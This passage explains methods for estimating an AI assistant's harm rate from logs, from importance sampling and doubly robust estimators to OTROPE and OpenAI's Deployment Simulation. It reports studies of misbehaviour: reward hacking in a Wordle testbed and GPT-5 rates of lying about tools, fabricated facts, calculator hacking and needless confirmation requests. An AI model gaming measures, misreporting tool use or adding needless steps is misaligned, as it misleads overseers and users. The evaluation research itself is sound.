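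In the medication example, the simplest good harm model is a table of the violation rates in the log: 1% for routine questions, 20% for detailed answers to sensitive ones and 2% for cautious answers to sensitive ones. Combining these in the new assistant's proportions gives 1.28%. But suppose the model's only input is whether an answer is detailed. The log has 8,600 detailed answers with 181 violations (2.10%) and 1,400 cautious answers with 19 violations (1.36%). The new assistant would give detailed answers in 82% of conversations, so the estimate is 0.82 × 2.10% + 0.18 × 1.36% = 1.97%, and the estimated improvement almost disappears. This model averages the detailed answers to sensitive questions with thousands of much safer detailed answers to routine ones, and a bigger log would not fix this.

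When harm depends on what happens later in a task, evaluators can use *fitted Q evaluation*, which applies the direct method step by step. Q(s,y) is the total harm to expect if the system gives response y in situation s and follows the new policy from then on. The evaluator starts at the last step, where Q is just the predicted harm of that step, and works backwards. At each earlier step, Q is the harm of the current response plus the average Q of the next situation s′:

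Q(s,y) = h(s,y) + E[Σy′ π1(y′|s′) Q(s′,y′)]

Suppose people who ask a sensitive question ask a second one 60% of the time after a detailed answer and 30% of the time after a cautious one. The new assistant's answer to a sensitive question violates the standard 3.8% of the time. A detailed first answer then has a Q of 20% + 0.6 × 3.8% = 22.3%, and a cautious one has a Q of 2% + 0.3 × 3.8% = 3.1%. The new policy gives a detailed first answer 10% of the time and a cautious one 90% of the time, so it produces about five violations per 100 such conversations. This method avoids multiplying ratios, whose product can become very large, but an error in the model of the last step carries over into every earlier step.

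*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version for agents. It trains a simulator of the agent's environment on old logs, which may come from an unknown mixture of models, and then runs the new agent inside the simulator. This also avoids ratios, but the simulator has little training data for situations that the old agents rarely reached, which a new agent may reach often.

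### Combining the two

Importance sampling fails when the weights are wrong, and the direct method fails when the harm model is wrong. The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct estimate, then uses the log to correct the harm model's errors:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) Σi wi [hi − ĥ(xi,yi)]

The estimator is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true harm rate as the log grows, if either part is right:

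- If the harm model is right, the differences hi − ĥ(xi,yi) average zero for every kind of response. The correction then disappears whatever the weights are, and the direct estimate is already correct.
- If the weights are right, the correction averages out to E over π1 of h minus E over π1 of ĥ. The direct estimate averages out to E over π1 of ĥ, so the model's predictions cancel and leave E over π1 of h.

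In the medication example, the crude harm model that gave 1.97% overestimates harm on routine questions and underestimates it on sensitive ones. With the correct weights, its errors in the log add up to a correction of −0.69 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 1.28%. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the old assistant gave detailed answers to 80% of sensitive questions, the weights become 0.125 and 4.5 instead of 0.2 and 1.8.

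| Method | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 1.28% | 1.48% |
| Doubly robust, good harm model | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Doubly robust, crude harm model | 1.28% | 1.30% |

The last figure is close even though the weights and the harm model are both wrong. Its bias is the average, over the old policy's responses, of the error in the weight times the error in the harm model. This is often small when both errors are moderate, but it can be very large when both are large. An unrecorded confounder can cause errors in both.

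A good harm model can also make the estimate less noisy, but probably not by much when violations are rare. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using the example of adverts that people click about 1 time in 1,000. Even a model that predicts this probability perfectly can barely predict whether a particular person will click, so subtracting its prediction removes very little noise. In the medication example, the standard error stays at 0.11 points even with a perfect harm model.

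### When the new model can answer the questions

A developer who can run the new model still has to correct the cheap grader's mistakes. Landesberg and Narayan describe one option that combines fresh responses with reweighted logs.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small expert-graded sample to correct a large machine-graded one. If ĝ is the grader's score, then

prediction-powered estimate = average ĝ on the new responses + average of (h − ĝ) on the expert-graded responses

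This is the doubly robust estimator with the grader as the harm model and every weight set to 1. If the experts graded a random sample of the new model's own responses, those weights are correct, and the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is.

Often, though, the expert grades belong to the old model's responses, because nobody has had time to grade the new ones. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, show that the estimate is then biased whenever the grader's average error differs between the two policies:

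bias = E over π0 of (h − ĝ) − E over π1 of (h − ĝ)

For example, the biased grader from the first section scored the old assistant at 1.55% and the new one at 1.67%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old shortfall of 0.45 points to the new score and gets 2.12%, which is further from the true rate of 1.28% than the uncorrected score and makes the new assistant look more harmful than the old one. The grader was too lenient on detailed answers and too strict on cautious ones, so its average error changed sign when cautious answers became more common. Weighting the errors by 0.2 and 1.8 gives a correction of −0.39 points, which recovers the true rate.

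A grader that misses the same fraction of every kind of violation can cause the same problem. The grader that missed exactly half of all violations scored the new assistant at 0.64%, and adding its error of 1.0 points on the old assistant gives 1.64%, which is too high. Prediction-powered inference requires the grader's average error to be the same on both assistants in percentage points, but a grader that always misses the same fraction makes smaller errors on a safer model. A developer who can run the new model should therefore have experts grade some of its responses.

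### Checks against live tests

The best evidence on how well these methods work comes from companies that later ran live tests. Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo, an advertising company that recommends products, compared estimates from logs with the results of 39 live tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. Criteo had recorded the probability of every product ranking it showed, so the researchers didn't have to estimate the old policy's probabilities.

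There were so many possible rankings that the weights still made ordinary and self-normalised estimates too noisy to support any decision, so the researchers *capped* the weights, replacing any above 100 with 100. Capping reduces noise but underestimates the outcomes of actions that the new policy chooses much more often than the old one does. In one test, the noise was acceptable only with a cap below about 100, but the researchers could guarantee a small bias only with a cap above 10²³.

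Dividing by the sum of the capped weights helped correct for the weight lost to capping, but it can give a wrong estimate when capping affects some groups more than others. In the paper's example, registered customers are 10% of users and bring in 10 units each under the old system and 12 under the new one, while everyone else brings in 1 under both. The true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But capping removes more of the weight from registered customers, so the estimate for the new system is 1.8, which makes it look worse than the old one. Correcting each group separately reduces this error, and correcting each context separately worked best.

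| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, self-normalised | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Corrected by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Corrected by context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Even the best estimator was wrong about almost half of the improvements it predicted. That accuracy can be good enough for choosing what to test next, but it would be weak grounds for a release.

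Results at Adyen, a payments company, were better. Its system suggests changes to a payment request, such as different metadata, to make a bank more likely to approve it. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that 58% of the company's live tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing a year. Adyen's system normally chose actions deterministically, so Egg used the small share of traffic where it chose at random. Over a year of tests, ordinary and self-normalised estimates correlated above 0.8 with live results every week. The volume of data seems to have helped, since most of the noise disappeared only after about a million transactions.

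At Adyen, the direct method's estimates correlated negatively with live results, and the doubly robust estimator's correlation was around zero. Egg blames a poor model of the outcomes. That explains the negative correlation, but the near-zero one remains puzzling, because a doubly robust estimate should be accurate even with a bad model if the weights are correct and the log is large. A developer who has run several releases could check for such surprises by testing each estimator on changes whose live results are known.

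Adyen uses the estimates to choose which candidates to test live. Egg and Gilotte and colleagues both argue that wrongly rejecting a good candidate is worse than wrongly accepting a bad one, because the live test will reveal the bad one. For harm, wrongly accepting a bad candidate is worse, because an estimate that is too optimistic exposes people in the live test to harm. Capping is also more dangerous for harm estimates, since it makes a harmful policy look safer, whereas it makes a better product look worse. A high correlation only shows that the estimates rise and fall with the real results. The estimates could all be half a percentage point too low, which would matter a great deal for a harm limit of 1%.

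### Logged human feedback

A new language model can write things the old one never wrote, which makes its harm harder to estimate from old logs. In an early application, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. They studied whether people's rankings of one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model, and counted a success when the model's first choice was also the human's favourite.

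The test on real text used 500 prompts, each with seven existing responses, and the probability that each of two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, would give each response. Phi-3 served as the logging policy, and the policies being evaluated were mixtures that moved gradually towards Llama 3. The task became harder as the mixtures came closer to Llama 3. Ordinary importance sampling was the least accurate method at every list length. When each list had more than two responses, the best method was a version of importance sampling that ignores the order of responses and uses only the probability that they appear together. This makes the weights less extreme, since three responses chosen from seven can form 210 ordered lists but only 35 sets. The direct method did well with two responses, mainly because people were often split almost evenly, so predicting 50% was usually about right.

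The experiment shows that old feedback can apply to a new model when both models choose from the same list of seven answers. A deployed model isn't limited to such a list, and the experiment measured human preference rather than harm.

Xiang and colleagues tested a method for open-ended text. They represent each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then give more weight to old expert-graded responses that resemble the new model's. The method doesn't require either model's probabilities. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, they estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models. They used the majority vote of several small language models as the grader. Their method's average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for prediction-powered inference, 13.0 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for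 importance sampling. The last two were at a disadvantage because the researchers had to estimate their weights with a classifier.

The advantage also depended on how the method represented meaning. With a simpler representation based on word counts, the error rose to 11.4 points, slightly above the doubly robust estimator's 10.5. These experiments measured how often people preferred an answer, which is a common outcome. For a violation that occurs in 1% of conversations, a log of the same size would contain far fewer informative cases.

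## Importance weights that look reliable and are not

Suppose the new medication assistant has an unnoticed fault. In 1% of conversations, it leaves out the emergency number when the person needs it. The old assistant made the same mistake in only 0.001% of conversations, or one in 100,000. Overlap therefore holds, importance sampling is unbiased, and a logged response with the fault has a weight of 1%/0.001% = 1,000.

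A log of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing no faulty response. The estimated rate of this harm is then 0%, and the standard error is also zero, because the harm is zero in every logged case. Nearly all the remaining logs contain one faulty response, which counts as 1,000 cases, so the ordinary estimate is 100% and the self-normalised one is about 50%. The ordinary estimates average 1% over many logs, but no single log produces an estimate near 1%.

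The true standard error is 10 percentage points, ten times the harm rate itself. A short derivation shows why. Let V0 and V1 be the rates at which the old and new policies commit a particular violation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives V1² = (E[wh])² ≤ E[w²h] × V0, and the variance of the ordinary estimate is (E[w²h] − V1²)/n. Together they give

standard error / V1 ≥ √[(1 − V0) / (n V0)]

For rare violations, the right-hand side is about 1/√(nV0), where nV0 is the expected number of these violations in the log, here 0.01. For a standard error of one fifth of the harm rate, the developer would need about 25 logged violations, which would take about 2.5 million conversations with the old assistant. The new assistant would produce 25 violations in about 2,500 conversations.

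A gap like this can reverse a decision. The log of 10,000 conversations from the earlier calculations has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it does, the developer would still estimate a harm rate of about 1.28%, when the true rate would be about 2.3%, which is worse than the old assistant's 2.0%.

Repeating the estimate on fresh samples may not reveal the problem either. In a simulation, Xiang and colleagues moved a target policy away from the logging policy in five steps and ran importance sampling on 200 datasets at each step. Between the third step and the fifth, the average error rose from 8.7 to 11.45, while its standard deviation fell from 8.8 to 0.000. By the fifth step almost every weight was practically zero, so the estimates were all close to zero as well.

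### What the usual checks detect

*Effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that a weighted sample is worth:

effective sample size = (Σi wi)² / Σi wi²

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. The medication log's weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 10,640, so its effective sample size is about 9,400. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum of 30% of the log's size, which keeps the variance within about 3.3 times that of an unweighted sample.

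For the missing emergency number, the effective sample size is 1,000 out of 1,000 when the log doesn't contain the fault and about 4 when it contains the fault once. A developer who rejects estimates with a low effective sample size would therefore keep only the logs that don't contain the fault.

Capping the weights (also called clipping), as Criteo did, reduces noise at the cost of bias. It also raises the effective sample size, even when the estimate gets worse:

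| Cap | Effective sample size, fault logged once | Estimate from that log | Average estimate over many logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 108 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 925 | 1% | 0.01% |

With a cap of 10, the effective sample size looks adequate, but the estimate includes on average only 1% of the harm. The 1% from that one log matches this figure by coincidence. The effective sample size is therefore worth reporting for the uncapped weights.

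*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) discusses what happens when a developer uses the estimates to choose between many candidate policies. A policy that would give none of the logged responses has weights of zero, so the ordinary estimate of its harm is also zero. Because harm is never negative, this is the lowest possible estimate, although the log contains no evidence about how the policy would behave. Self-normalising corrects for this, because it divides by the same small weights.

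*Tail diagnostics* are meant to show whether more data would bring much larger weights. The usual one, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest weights, from w(1) down to w(k):

1/α = (1/k) Σj log(w(j)/w(k))

The tail index α describes how quickly large weights become rare. If α is 2, a quarter as many weights exceed 200 as exceed 100, and if α is 1, half as many do. Below 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, so a standard error calculated from the log is unreliable. Below 1, their average is also infinite. Correct weights average 1, so a measured α below 1 means that the probabilities are wrong or that the log is too small to show where the tail ends. The index is calculated only from weights that have already appeared, so it would not reveal a problem in a log of 1,000 equal weights.

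The average weight is sometimes more informative. In a log with no examples of the emergency-number fault, it is 0.99 instead of 1, and the 0.01 shortfall is exactly the share of the new assistant's behaviour missing from the log. In the medication example, random variation alone moves the average of 1,000 weights by about 0.008, so this shortfall would not stand out. It would stand out in a log of 10,000, provided the developer knew both models' exact probabilities, but a fault in 0.1% of conversations would still go undetected. Self-normalising hides the shortfall because it forces the average to be 1.

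Even a large log can have a tiny effective sample size when responses are long. Suppose the new model's probability for each token differs from the old model's by an independent lognormal factor. If these factors typically differ from 1 by 5%, the effective sample size for 200-token answers is about 61% of the log. It falls to 14% if they differ by 10%, and to 0.03% if they differ by 20%.

### A benchmark of stabilised weights

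Landesberg and Narayan expected less extreme weights to make old logs usable for language models. They took 5,000 opening questions from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 that had usable probabilities from every model. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The target policies were a copy of it run with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 scored every response as the reference grader, and GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, supplied the cheap scores. The researchers ran 13 estimators with different sample sizes and numbers of GPT-5 labels, repeating each combination 50 times.

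To stabilise the weights, they replaced each one with a smoothed value based only on the cheap grader's score. They combined versions that rose with the score and versions that fell with it, limited the variance, and rescaled the result to average 1. Responses with similar scores then had similar weights, so no single response could dominate the estimate.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, original | Effective sample size, stabilised | Tail index, original | Coverage |
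|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old model | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | 79.6% |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | 25.6% |

After stabilising, every tail index was above 10, so the weights passed both checks easily. The rankings were still no better than chance:

| Method (best version of each) | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
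|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 38% |
| Importance sampling, stabilised weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, original weights | 79% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 94% |
| Fresh responses, raw cheap scores | 91% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated scores | 94% |

Guessing would get 50%. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, so a method that recognised only that policy and guessed the rest would get about 70%. The stabilised weights got 47%, so they can't have reliably picked out even a policy designed to be bad. The doubly robust estimator did well because it also used fresh responses, and the logs added nothing to its accuracy.

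The high effective sample sizes may help explain the failure. When weights average 1, the weighted estimate differs from the unweighted average of the logged scores by the covariance between weights and scores, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. At an effective sample size of 95.4%, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. The estimate for the new system prompt therefore had to stay within 0.22 standard deviations of the old model's average score, whatever the new responses were like. Stabilising the weights seems to have made the estimate for each new policy close to a measurement of the old one.

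That would also explain why the typical error of the stabilised estimates, excluding the unhelpful policy, was only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as small as with fresh responses. If the other policies had similar scores, repeating the old model's score would be nearly right for all of them but useless for telling them apart. The 95% confidence intervals were too cautious, containing the true value 99% of the time. The effective sample size would have misled anyone who looked at it, but the width of the intervals showed that the estimates were uncertain.

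The copy of the old model is a useful test because its weights should all have been 1, for an effective sample size of 100%. The original figure was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the causes were randomness in the provider's system and mismatches in how the software splits text into tokens. A developer who gets a result like this for a copy shouldn't trust the weights for a different model. Many outside auditors can't calculate the weights, because the researchers found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer the necessary probabilities for their chat models.

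### Coverage and its limits

The last column of the first table gives the researchers' own measure, *target-typicality coverage*. They score each response by its average negative log-probability per token under the new model, so less probable responses score higher. Coverage is the share of logged responses that score below a cut-off, set so that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below it. For the larger model, coverage was only 19%.

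Landesberg and Narayan relate coverage to a lower bound on the standard error. Let α be the share of the new policy's responses in the typical region and β the share of the old policy's. Then

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²)

σ is the smallest random variation in the score of any response in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within it. The variance of a weighted score is at least σ² times the region's contribution to the average squared weight. The weights in the region average α/β, so the region contributes at least β × (α/β)² = α²/β. If the two policies spread their responses differently within the region, the contribution is larger by a factor of 1 + χ².

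For the larger model, α/√β is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1, so poor coverage alone would only double the standard error. The researchers report a 24-fold increase in total, most of which must come from the uneven spread. For the new system prompt, the increase was 61-fold even though coverage was better, at 49%. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to an estimate's precision. The researchers also say they can't separate the effect of poor coverage from that of the faulty probabilities.

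In a simulation, importance sampling could be unreliable even when the probabilities were correct. With exact weights and a medium or large difference between policies, coverage fell from above 80% for 25-token responses to below 1% for 400-token ones. The typical error of importance sampling rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01.

The researchers recommend relying on logs only when coverage is at least 70%. In their benchmark, only the copy of the old model passed. This rule can still miss rare harms, because the typical region leaves out the most surprising tenth of the new model's responses, and a fault in 1% of conversations can lie entirely outside it. The bound is also uninformative if a grader always gives the same verdict on the same response, because σ is then zero. The earlier bound, based on the number of logged violations, still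 applies.

### Calibrating the grader and checking it again

The best method in the benchmark worked without importance weights. It used fresh responses that all had cheap scores, and a small share of them also had trusted scores. The method uses *isotonic regression* to fit a curve that converts cheap scores into trusted ones and never slopes downwards. For example, if responses with a cheap score of 80 have an average trusted score of 70, the curve converts 80 to 70. The recommended version also uses response length to correct for the cheap grader's bias towards long answers.

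Calibration improved the ranking only from 91% to 94%, so most of the advantage over the logs came from running the new model. Calibration mattered much more for levels, where it cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. The confidence intervals also have to account for uncertainty about the fitted curve. Intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs. Refitting the curve on 2,000 resampled datasets and correcting its remaining bias raised coverage to about 95%. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the full set of prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling the full set.

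A calibration curve can give biased estimates when the mix of good and bad responses changes. In a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibration method with the Rogan–Gladen correction. When the calibration and test data matched, calibration was far more precise, with a typical error of 0.004 compared with 0.061. But when they calibrated on data in which 30% of cases were positive and tested on data in which about 51% were, calibration gave an estimate 0.14 too low, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased. If a revision makes violations much rarer, calibration could overestimate their rate for the same reason.

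Landesberg and Narayan therefore add a *mean-residual check*. The developer collects 50 to 200 trusted labels on the new policy's own responses and tests whether the trusted scores differ on average from the calibrated ones. In the benchmark, the copy, the new prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful policy failed because the cheap grader had overrated its answers, and its trusted scores were on average 0.31 lower than the calibrated ones. When a policy fails, the researchers' rule is to recalibrate or report no level for it.

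An average difference of 0.31 is easy to detect, but a grader's failure to catch rare violations is harder to detect. If the grader misses every violation by the new medication assistant, the average difference is 1.28 percentage points. With 200 labels, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the grader would usually pass. The developer would need about 600 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. A grader that is too strict on some answers and too lenient on others can also pass, because only the average has to be right.

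### Weights and reward hacking

A low effective sample size might be a sign that something has gone wrong, since it can mean that the new policy behaves very differently from the old one. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tests this idea on *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score on a flawed measure while getting worse at the real task. The task was Wordle, in which players have six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The flawed measure gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

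The player was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and it could choose from only 156 words, so the researcher could calculate every weight exactly. A well-behaved version played 2,000 logged games and chose a word at random 15% of the time, which guaranteed overlap. After seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, the researcher trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

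| Policy | Actual flawed score | Estimate from the log | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 64% |
| Trained on the flawed measure, but not hacking | 0.382 | 0.396 | 48% |
| Worse on both measures | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% |
| Genuine improvement | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% |
| Mild hacking | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% |
| Hacking, but solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% |
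| Severe hacking | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% |

The effective sample size rounded to zero for all three hacking policies in the table. It was also low for the genuine improvement, whose 3% fell below the 5% minimum the researcher had set in advance. The policy that had become worse at everything passed with 12%. A low effective sample size therefore shows that a policy's behavior differs from the logged behavior, but someone has to run the policy to find out whether the change is good. An estimate can also be right despite a low effective sample size. The one for severe hacking was correct to three decimal places, though nobody could have known that from the log.

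The largest weight was even less useful, since it was smaller for the hacking policy that solved more games (64) than for the genuine improvement (169). With an effective sample size that rounds to zero and no weight above 64, the hacking policy's weights must have averaged less than about a third of what they should have. The log contained so few games like that policy's that very large weights never appeared. An unnormalised estimate put the policy's score at 0.194 instead of 0.524. If the score had measured harm, the policy would have looked less than half as harmful as it was.

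The researcher then looked for a sign of hacking that didn't depend on distance from the log. They adjusted a harmless policy until the variance of its weights roughly matched that of the hacking policy that solved more games, then compared the two using six diagnostics. Several diagnostics separated the policies, but the researcher had decided in advance that a diagnostic must track the gap between flawed and true scores better than it tracked the variance, and none did. Another measure looked promising, the share of moves that the old policy would almost never have chosen. It was at most 5% for the harmless policies and 15% to 16% for the hacking ones. However, the researcher hadn't tested a hacking policy that uses ordinary moves or a good policy that uses unusual ones.

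The experiment is weak evidence about language models in general because it used one random seed for the weight estimates, a half-billion-parameter model, games of at most six moves, and one flawed measure. Hacking that a model learns by itself may also look different from hacking it copies from a script. One supposed hacking policy failed to replicate, and the researcher withdrew it.

### Matching responses by meaning

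Two models rarely write exactly the same answer, but they often write answers that mean the same thing. OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, relies on this. It has four steps:

1. Convert every prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. Calculate the distance cij between each old response i and each new response j.
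3. Choose weights for the old responses that make the weighted set as close as possible to the new set.
4. Average the cheap scores of the new responses, then add the weighted average of the cheap grader's errors on the old ones.

The third step uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If Γij is the amount of weight moved from old response i to new response j, the method minimises Σij Γij cij. Each of the N new responses must receive a total of 1/N, and the weight of an old response is whatever it sends out. Since the old weights are free to vary, the cheapest plan is simple: every new response takes all its weight from the nearest old one. An old response that is nearest to 30 of 1,000 new ones gets a weight of 3%. (The researchers use a smoothed version that spreads the weight over several neighbours.) The estimate is then

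(1/N) Σj ĝ(new response j) + Σi wi [hi − ĝ(old response i)]

The method assumes that the grader makes the same error on a new response as on the old responses closest to it.

The main gain on real data came from combining the weights with the grader. On RewardBench 2, a collection of model responses with human preferences, Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people preferred answers from a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers. The graders alone were off by 29.6 percentage points and the weighted human labels alone by 25.8, but the combination was off by only 6.6. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, OTROPE's average error was 8.8 points, compared with 12.2 for prediction-powered inference and 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator. However, OTROPE's error was much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points over ten runs, compared with 0.7 for the other two methods, which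 were wrong by about the same amount each time.

It also has trouble when the policies are far apart. In the five-step simulation, its average error grew from 0.24 at the first step to 6.2 at the last, compared with 11.45 for importance sampling at the last step. The embedding in that simulation already contained the one feature of the response that affected the outcome, an advantage that real text doesn't offer. In theory, more data also improves the estimate slowly, because one part of the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of expert grades and d is roughly the number of independent ways in which responses vary in meaning. If d is 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many grades.

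Another weakness is that the weights always add up to 1. A new response with no close counterpart is still matched to a distant one, so the average weight can't show that a close counterpart is missing, as it sometimes can in importance sampling. The average distance between matched responses would be a better warning, but only for differences that the embedding captures.

Small differences in wording can matter a lot for harm. "You can take these two together" and "You can't take these two together" may have very similar embeddings, but for a dangerous pair of drugs only the first is a violation. The proof that OTROPE converges assumes that the cheap grader's error changes gradually with meaning, which is a weaker assumption than that harm itself does. If the grader judges both sentences correctly, its error is zero on both, and matching them does no damage. The method fails when the grader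 also misses the difference.

Suppose that in 1% of conversations the new medication assistant wrongly tells people they can combine two drugs, while the old one always gave the correct warning. Each dangerous answer is matched to a correct old answer, on which the grader made no error. If the grader misses all the dangerous answers, the estimate of harm is too low by 1 percentage point. If it catches 80% of them, the estimate is too low by 0.2 points. More expert grades on the old assistant's answers would not reduce either error. Expert grades on the new assistant's answers would help, but a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

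## Replaying real conversations with the changed model

Old logs say little about faults that the old assistant almost never committed. A developer who can run the new assistant can look for them directly: take a real conversation, cut it off after the user's last message, have the new assistant write the next response, and grade that response. The estimate is a plain average over n logged contexts:

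replay estimate = (1/n) Σi h(xi, yi′), with each yi′ drawn from π1(y|xi)

Importance sampling needs the ratio π1/π0 because the logged responses come from the old model. In a replay, the changed model writes the responses, so every weight is 1 and neither model's probabilities are needed. Replaying 10,000 medication questions gives an estimate of 1.28% on average, with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Replaying helps most with a fault like the missing emergency number, which a log of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly not contain. A replay of the same 1,000 would produce about ten examples, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing none.

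The replayed contexts still come from conversations with the old assistant. That doesn't matter for an opening question, but later contexts include the old assistant's answers and the user's reactions to them. In the earlier example, people asked a second sensitive question 60% of the time after a detailed answer and 30% after a cautious one. A hundred opening questions therefore led to 45 follow-ups with the old assistant and would lead to 33 with the new one, but a replay includes all 45. The old assistant's detailed answers also appear in the context as the new assistant's own, so it may keep answering in the same detail.

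### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams and colleagues turned replay into a forecasting procedure called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
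3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important ones to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the share of responses flagged as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The first step samples messages, so a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This works for estimating the rate of violations per response, which is what the researchers forecast, but not the share of users who encounter a violation. They replayed only one response per prefix because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

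The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded temporary chats, Enterprise customers, and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

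They compared replay with two simpler methods. The first used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set in release decisions, and it covered nine of the categories. The second method assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

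### How good the forecasts were

Across three releases and nine shared categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no violations from any model and so gave no predicted direction. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and replay was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

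OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Rates range from about 2 to 322 cases per 100,000 responses across categories, so even out-of-date rates correlate well with current ones. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

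Some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses, show how uneven the results were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
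| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer with only GPT-5.2's figures would have missed the tripling in lies about tools. Trusting the replay, however, would have led them to expect fabricated facts to halve and calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, to almost disappear. The replay's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

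To compare methods across all the categories, the researchers scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the observed count of K cases in N responses:

loss = −(1/N) [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

By this measure, replay did better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its advantage on lies about tools and its disadvantage on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine tenths of the remaining gap.

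The conclusions also shifted as the forecasts and data changed. The table gives p-values, the probability of an advantage at least this large if replay were really no better:

| Version | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

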